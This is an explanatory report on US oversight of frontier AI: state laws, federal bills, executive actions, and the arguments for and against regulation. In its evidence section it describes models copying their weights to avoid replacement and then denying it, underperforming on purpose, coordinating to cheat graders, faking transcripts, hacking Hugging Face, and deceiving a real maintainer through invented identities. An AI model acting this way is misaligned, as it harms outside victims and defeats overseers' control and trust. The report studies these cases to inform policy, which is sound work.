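# Government oversight of frontier AI in the United States: proposals and obstacles

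## Terms, institutions and the state of US law in December 2026

Government oversight of frontier AI is the set of rules, tests and legal powers that public authorities use to try to prevent large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems. In the United States, most of these are still proposals. As of 6 December 2026, Congress had enacted no statute on frontier AI. Three states (California, New York and Illinois) had passed their own, and the White House relied mainly on voluntary promises from companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious federal bills under consideration on 4 December.

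### Frontier models and how developers build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the research for governments, mentions writing code, creating realistic images and answering expert-level questions in mathematics and science.

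Legislators identify frontier models by the computation used in training because "most capable" is too vague for a statute. All three state laws treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵. Training computation is only a proxy for capability, and probably a worsening one. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. The training count excludes that additional computation.

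Initial training is the long and expensive part. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular tasks and teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. A government could intervene as early as initial training, by requiring notice of large training runs or by limiting them. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would let a federal body limit how fast a developer's models gain capability.

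Developers test a model during training and again before release. At either point, a government could run its own tests, require the developer to give an outside tester access, or just read the developer's results.

Companies often use a new model in-house before releasing it to customers. A rule that starts at public release would miss anything that goes wrong during that period, so some bills also cover the time before release. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026, would require large developers to explain publicly how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

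A company can release a model to everyone, sell access to it, or restrict it to a short list of partners, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model for cybersecurity. Before release, a government could ask for early access to the model or make release conditional on its approval. After release, it can require reports of serious incidents or order the company to withdraw the model. Withdrawal works only while the developer runs the model on servers it controls, because anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy running once the company has published the weights.

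### Terms for testing, control and federal law

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give a model a copy of a bank's software with a known flaw and record whether the model finds and exploits it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which may change how it behaves. A model that detects that the bank does not exist might leave the flaw alone, then exploit a similar one at a real bank. Bengio and colleagues report that models now make this distinction more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

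Scheming means that a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals while hiding its aims or abilities. A model would be scheming if it failed the bank test on purpose because it had worked out that a high score would lead its developer to retrain it. Evaluation awareness alone is not scheming, since a model can recognise a test and have nothing to hide. A model with both traits would be the hardest kind to catch by testing, because it could behave well only when it recognised a test.

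Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release, as when a company has an unreleased model write code for its successor. Loss of control means that a model acts outside the control of its developer or user, for example by copying itself to a rented server and running there after its developer has shut down the original.

Most frontier bills target catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and each sets its own threshold. The Great American AI Act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The main document such laws require is a frontier AI framework, a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing that risk.

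Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. For three years, the same draft would preempt state rules on the development of AI models, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal floor is a minimum standard that leaves states free to require more. For example, if Congress gave developers fifteen days to report an incident and California could still require them to report within three, the federal rule would be a floor. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained to Roll Call that the June draft set a ceiling. Federal drafting has since moved closer to Carson's position, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would preempt stronger state laws.

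### Who the actors are

Three companies build the strongest American models: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, also develop large models. Nvidia designs most of the chips that all these companies depend on.

Apollo Research is an outside evaluator that specialises in testing models for scheming. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and reviews developers' claims about risk. Neither has legal authority, so they see only what developers agree to show them.

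The government's own tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It too relies on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been partners since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can test the models' underlying capabilities.

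Congress could turn any of this into a legal duty, but a bill must pass committee, the full House and the Senate, and then get the president's signature. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The best-known frontier AI bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

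The White House has changed course more than once. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies and built on them with a broad order on AI safety (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024; Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his new term. In June 2026 he issued his own order, which set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to advanced models. A legal briefing on Mondaq calls this a notable departure, given that revocation. In September six companies signed a White House accord on safety practices, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. An AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now deals with the signatories.

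The legislation has come from the states, first California with SB 53, then New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement mechanisms, and OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills.

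### Five strengths of rule

Oversight proposals differ mostly in how much they would let a government require. Nearly all of them fall into five levels, from weakest to strongest.

1. Voluntary commitment: a developer makes a promise and can drop it without breaking any law.
2. Required disclosure: the developer must publish or report information, such as its safety plan or a serious incident, and readers judge it for themselves.
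3. Required outside assessment: someone independent must examine the developer, much as an accountant audits a listed company.
4. Government-set standards: a public body decides what is safe enough, and the developer must meet that standard.
5. Power to stop a model: the government can forbid or suspend a model's training, use or release.

Federal policy on frontier models, as written, is voluntary. Under the June order, a developer may give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. The signatories of the September accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but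 Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

California and New York have passed disclosure laws under which large developers must publish frameworks and transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. In early December 2026 only California's duties were in force, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that late amendments brought the New York law closer to California's. Lawyers at Akerman compare the disclosure rules in the Illinois law to federal securities law, which requires a company to give investors the facts without any government ruling on whether its shares are a good buy.

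Illinois's law is the first in any state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini say most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the rest later. In early December 2026, therefore, no frontier AI law in force required developers to hire an auditor. Auditors will assess compliance with the act, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe.

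No American statute sets safety standards for frontier models or creates a specific power to stop one. All three federal bills would let the government block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act would also have the government set safety standards, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding ones.

The executive branch's practice is harder to classify. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. It relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government gives approvals. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had used export-control powers to restrict foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models, according to Huxiu's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026). Huxiu is a Chinese business outlet and its account is secondhand,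 so the details deserve some caution. But American observers describe much the same thing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes a de facto licensing system under a framework that the administration had not published by mid-October, and Hashim and colleagues think a formal licensing bill would in effect write the current approach into law. If they are right, a developer in December 2026 was formally subject to the weakest kind of rule but in practice faced something close to the strongest, with no published standards for what would pass.

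### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety | Federal Register |
| 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic begin testing partnerships with the government | Axios |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order | Mondaq |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, the first state frontier AI law | Gluck |
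| 19 December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Gluck |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs an order on voluntary early access to models | Skadden |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits | Morrison Foerster |
| 23 July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | LegiScan |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
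| 3 December 2026 | The White House publishes the signatories' first deadlines | Stan |

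## Tests and incidents behind the calls for regulation

Researchers have given lawmakers evidence, including at a Senate hearing in September 2026, that frontier models sometimes deceive people and break rules to complete a task. Until the summer of 2026, most of this evidence came from experiments in which a tester invented a situation and watched what the model did. Then, in July, AI agents attacked real organisations during two tests, one at OpenAI and one at the UK AI Security Institute. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take many steps on its own, such as running commands or opening web pages.

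### Experiments on scheming

Apollo Research published the best-known early experiments in December 2024, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. The researchers gave six models a goal, a simulated computer and files containing a reason to deceive someone. In one set-up, a model with the goal of expanding renewable energy read a memo saying that its developer would soon replace it with a model that had other priorities. Some models copied what they took to be their own weights onto the replacement's server, then denied it when asked. In another set-up, the model read in the files that the developer would remove its mathematical knowledge if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly.

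Five of the six models Apollo tested schemed in at least one set-up, so models in 2024 could already devise and carry out a deceptive plan. How often they would do so in ordinary use remained unknown, because Apollo had given them a motive and usually told them to pursue their goal at all costs.

Apollo and OpenAI next tried to train the behaviour away. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), they taught OpenAI's o3 model to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

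Evaluation awareness makes that drop hard to interpret. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this belief reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 recognising tests more often. The study shows that training can change a model's behaviour in tests, but not whether the rate of covert actions would stay at 0.4% outside them.

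### Graders and written reasoning

Research from 2026 examines where such behaviour might come from. In reinforcement learning, a grader (often a program) scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training therefore rewards any attempt the grader accepts, even if the model has not done the task the developer wanted.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI tested whether training makes a model try to satisfy its grader as a goal in itself. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the behavior the grader rewarded more often. This shows that ordinary training can push a model toward favoring its grader without anyone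 intending it. It doesn't show that today's products put graders ahead of users, because the study covered a single run of an older model, without the safety training that a released product gets.

Researchers who look for misbehavior in AI models rely heavily on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Google accidentally made this evidence less reliable in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so the training would have seemed to work if only those were counted. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. One faulty run can't show how general the effect is, and taking a shortcut is very different from plotting against a developer. Still,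 a regulator who rewarded companies for clean-looking reasoning could end up with models that write less about what they do without behaving any better.

AI models cheated in at least one in six of their successful completions of METR's hardest tasks, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. This was a judgement about what could happen, but agents at OpenAI had by then begun to organise among themselves.

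### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. CNAS called it the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and hacking another company.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent gets a target program and a specified flaw, and proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. It relied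 on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the models off the internet.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. According to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task.

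METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the flags they had. But the agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a second checker would read the record of their actions and disqualify any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not installed such a checker, but the agents spent the next few days trying to fool it.

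The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project, because agents went looking there for details of the scoring system. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them. According to OpenAI, over the next three days agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On the way they took over an application that another organisation was running on a rented cloud server. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement.

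Accounts differ on how many agents took part. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports "thousands" on the message board. The better figures come from METR, whose investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which are complete records of what each agent wrote and did. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. To check for gaps, the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that sent them, and judged that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The 700 agents were copies of two models, so their number indicates the scale of the attack, but they are not 700 independent observations of how models behave.

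#### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents began leaving one another notes during training runs, which is part of the case for testing models in training as well as before release. Late that month, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but decided they did not need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked the shared service offline, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day.

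Hugging Face had cut off the intruders by 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the attackers were its agents until 20 July, after a new alert about activity inside its own network and nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI accepts with hindsight that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed several signs and failed to act on others.

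#### What the outside investigators concluded

OpenAI let in three outsiders for a total of six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. Their main finding was that, in a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system, and it was the primary motive for about 60%.

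The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but METR found that doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security. A more typical agent wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None alerted a human, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so.

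Agents faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the fakes investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak, although agents put innocent-looking descriptions on malicious files they sent to Hugging Face.

The incident was clearly a loss of control, since the agents acted without OpenAI's authorisation or knowledge. The case for calling it scheming is weaker, because most of the deception targeted a grader. It looks more like the behaviour in the study by Højmark and colleagues, in which models learn to tailor their behaviour to whatever scores them. That link is still a guess. The seven questions OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

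The investigators also could not read most of the material themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the analysis. METR cannot rule out that the copies misled them. Axios reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The sequence of events is fairly well established, since message records and the two companies' logs support it. The percentages for motive are less reliable, because an AI system produced them and nobody had time to check them closely.

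Within about a week, Senator Maria Cantwell cited the incident at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. CNAS used it to argue for mandatory incident reports that cover internal models. The incident supports that argument well, because the model that did most of the damage was not meant for release.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's testing systems.

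AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. In each run, an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

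In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can use and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI noticed the activity after about three days and then shut down every run within an hour.

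These agents did not escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem unsolvable by permitted means. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the faulty instructions only partly explain the behavior.

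Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but that isn't a reliable rate. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. The runs also influenced one another, because that agent left public messages inviting other agents on the same challenge to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. The test shows that a frontier model can deceive real people at length without anyone telling it to, but gives little idea of how often this happens.

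AISI's first report found mixed evidence on whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other companies' models, though less prominently. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less, according to AISI's accompanying post (2026).

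The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. This happened in the 2025 study of o3, and it made the model look better behaved than it was. Mythos 5, however, seems to have used the same suspicion as an excuse to behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. The advice seems sound, but the people in the rebuilt exercise really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was true there, though its reasons were bad.

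### Objections to the evidence

Critics can fairly call the scenarios artificial. Apollo's early tests relied on planted memos, and AISI itself describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent", because it is harder to establish what a model will do than what it can do. The July incidents had real victims, but they too began with hacking contests, some of which were impossible to win fairly. Few businesses would give an agent work like that, but businesses do give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible. In the earliest episode in OpenAI's account, on 8 May, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. It responded by trying to break through its network restrictions.

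OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, and METR thinks the usual filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. Because these safeguards were missing, the incidents are weak evidence that an ordinary ChatGPT customer is in danger. They are much better evidence about use inside a developer, where staff run models with fewer restrictions. Some outsiders also have fewer restrictions. Anthropic's partners get Mythos 5 without the filters built into its public counterpart, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Filters can also block hacking attempts without making a model less likely to make them.

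Few serious incidents have come to light, and Anthropic has the best data on this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. In all four, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That result is reassuring, and advocates of regulation ought to mention it more often. However, the incident rate should be calculated from the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, because a model without access has little chance to attack anyone. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed one of the four cases.

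For other developers, the public has to rely on what they disclose. According to CNAS, an OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while" internally. Greenblatt thinks such incidents may go unreported because companies feel more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than problems confined to their own systems. The known cases are a minimum, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many more there have been.

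Finally, many of the witnesses have something at stake. Outside evaluators would gain work and influence from laws that require outside evaluation, and some already hold firm views about the risk. Cotra told Axios that the solution is rules "enforced uniformly and fairly", and in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which could make them less critical. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also admits that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid scaring companies off future investigations.

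The developers were describing their own failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct of the company's model "a severe form of dishonesty". Parties with no stake in the evaluators' business also confirm the central events. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI later found in the agents' files. GitHub, which hosts the project that Mythos 5 targeted, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

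## Arguments for and against government oversight

Even if AI models misbehave, government oversight of the companies that build them may be unnecessary. The companies might fix the problem on their own, courts might make them pay for damage, or potential victims might get better at protecting themselves. Supporters of oversight have to show that these responses would not be enough, and most rely on some mix of five arguments.

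### Harm to outsiders and the cost of waiting

Frontier AI can injure people who never agreed to the risk, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing losses that other people bear, which economists call externalities. If both claims are true, an AI company will take more risk than the public would accept unless someone makes it account for those losses.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made this argument when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. He wrote in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Four advocacy groups sued five developers the same month. Their suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists victims including the University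 of New Mexico, whose digital library an agent tried to hack, and the Philadelphia police, who received a false report from an agent.

The groups also quote the developers' executives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Some of the other quotations are weaker evidence. The groups cite a 2015 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but even a plaintiff in another case concedes in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking.

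Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a developer could spend three more months on safety before releasing a model. The delay would cost it $400 million, with $60 million from postponed sales and $340 million from customers switching to a rival. The extra work would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%, reducing the expected loss by $1 billion. But the developer would bear only a tenth of that loss, through damage to its own business, so the delay is worth just $100 million to it and it has an incentive to release the model now. Society would be better off with the delay, which would cost society only $60 million because the other $340 million would move from one company to another.

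The argument from competition is that a developer that slows down alone loses customers. Every developer knows this, so each one releases early even if all of them would rather wait, and only a rule binding all of them can remove the penalty for caution. To illustrate this with the same numbers, suppose the rival faces the same choice. If both wait, neither loses customers, and each comes out $40 million ahead of where it would be if both released at once. The table gives the developer's result in millions of dollars, measured against that same baseline.

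| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | +40 | −300 |
| Developer releases | +340 | 0 |

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and miss out on the $40 million. A rule that made them wait would leave both better off and spare everyone else an expected loss of $1.8 billion.

This depends heavily on the inputs, and nobody has good figures for them. If three months of extra work cut the chance of an accident by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the rule would cost $60 million to prevent $10 million in expected losses. Much of the disagreement about oversight is about how much the extra work would reduce the chance of an accident.

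Rivals could also agree among themselves to wait, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that AI companies have lobbied for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, wants to refuse it. He complained that the companies say they would love regulation but "want to write all the regulations".

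### What developers know and what they promise

Another argument for oversight is that the law has to require disclosure because outsiders cannot judge a model's risks without facts that only its developer holds, and the developer has reasons to keep bad news to itself. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that policymakers do not know how many incidents there have been because companies may never report many of them (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

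Bonta's investigation gives this some support. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, far more than the number of publicly known cases. According to the California Attorney General, the company then refused to give details of all the incidents. It answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and many of the incidents could be trivial. Still, even with subpoena power, the state got a total without the records needed to interpret it. A disclosure law could specify in advance what a company has to report, which would leave less to argue about afterwards.

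Twelve companies published or updated frontier AI frameworks, which set out their voluntary promises about safety, in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. But competition gives companies a reason to drop these promises when they become expensive to keep. Anyone who thinks the public needs them kept will therefore want the law to require them.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. If a court agrees, the case would show that a company's promises are partly enforceable, since California can sue the company for misleading the public about them. But a company can protect itself against such a suit by promising less.

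### Powers that only a government has

An inspector checking a developer's claims may need the unreleased model, its training records and logs of what its agents did. The company has good reasons to keep these from rivals and thieves. A government can compel the company to hand them over, punish anyone who leaks them, and order the company to stop using a model when the government and the company disagree. No auditor or research group can do all of that on its own authority, so oversight that needs these powers requires a government.

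Another argument for oversight is democratic accountability. Decisions about frontier models may expose everyone to risk, and voters can remove officials who accept too much of it but cannot remove a company's board. Congress can also compel testimony. According to Hawley, Altman declined an invitation to the September hearing, a refusal that a private inquiry would have to accept but that Congress can answer with a subpoena. These arguments don't prove that officials would use their powers well, and several of the objections start from the suspicion that they wouldn't.

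### The lead over China

One argument against safety rules is that they would slow American developers, China would not accept similar limits, and the United States would lose an advantage that matters for its security. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told a hearing. Democrats have raised the worry too, and Gary Peters of Michigan said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place".

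Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would go without limits. He asked why a country that has severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its tightly controlled economy. The question is fair but addresses only part of the objection, because the Chinese government could keep agents under tight control at home and still let its developers train new models as fast as they can.

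LaCasse reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested requiring developers to put fewer resources into improving their models' capabilities. Kokotajlo argued that this would slow China's frontier progress too. That would make sense if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying or learning from American advances, but not if they can make the same advances on their own.

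Competition with China is a serious objection to a long pause or a slow licensing process, but a weak one to a requirement to publish a safety plan or report an incident, which takes staff time but need not delay a model. Even a 30-day check before every release would set the whole schedule back only once, by about a month, because the developer could train the next model during the check. Ernst also wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development, so not everyone who raises competition with China opposes oversight.

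### Immature science

Binding standards need a reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and the evidence on scheming and evaluation awareness suggests that nobody has one yet. A standard written too early could force companies to spend money on the wrong tests and be hard to repeal. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

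Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, unintentionally gave the critics a good example. When Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen reasoning in an OpenAI model that was not fully understandable. He told senators that there was no reliable technical solution. A law requiring developers to monitor their models' reasoning might therefore demand something that nobody can do properly for some models.

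Supporters of oversight reply that ignorance is a reason to collect evidence. Incident reports and outside access would produce the data that later standards need, and they do little harm if the first guesses about risk turn out wrong. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at the same hearing that the country could not wait years for a fully developed system of AI governance. The reply works well for disclosure and testing but less well for a fixed pass mark, on which the critics have the stronger argument for now.

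### Large firms, open models and abuse of power

Compliance has fixed costs. An audit that costs $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but a quarter of revenue for one that earns $20 million. Rules could therefore protect the largest developers from competition, and Hawley's complaint about who wants to write them suggests one way that could happen. The usual answer is to exempt small developers, as the state laws do through their computation threshold. This protects most startups today, but it does less for a company trying to grow into a rival of the largest developers, since it would have to pay for compliance before it had their revenue.

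Oversight is harder to design for open models, because a duty to monitor how people use a model, or to be able to withdraw it, would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. A requirement to test models before release would still allow publication, and the case for it is stronger for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't recall weights once they are published. Critics are right, however, that rules written with companies like OpenAI in mind could make open release illegal even if no legislator intended that.

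An administration that can block models could use that power to punish a company that has annoyed the president, or let a favoured one through. The reports of unpublished approval decisions in 2026 make this more than a theoretical worry, but they also weaken it as an argument against legislation, because they suggest that the executive branch can already restrict models without a specific statute. A law could require officials to publish their reasons, set a time limit on any order and give the company a quick hearing in court, but it would also make the power permanent and easier to use. Whether such a law would be an improvement depends on how closely the courts would check the evidence, and judges tend to defer to the executive when it cites national security.

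### Resilience

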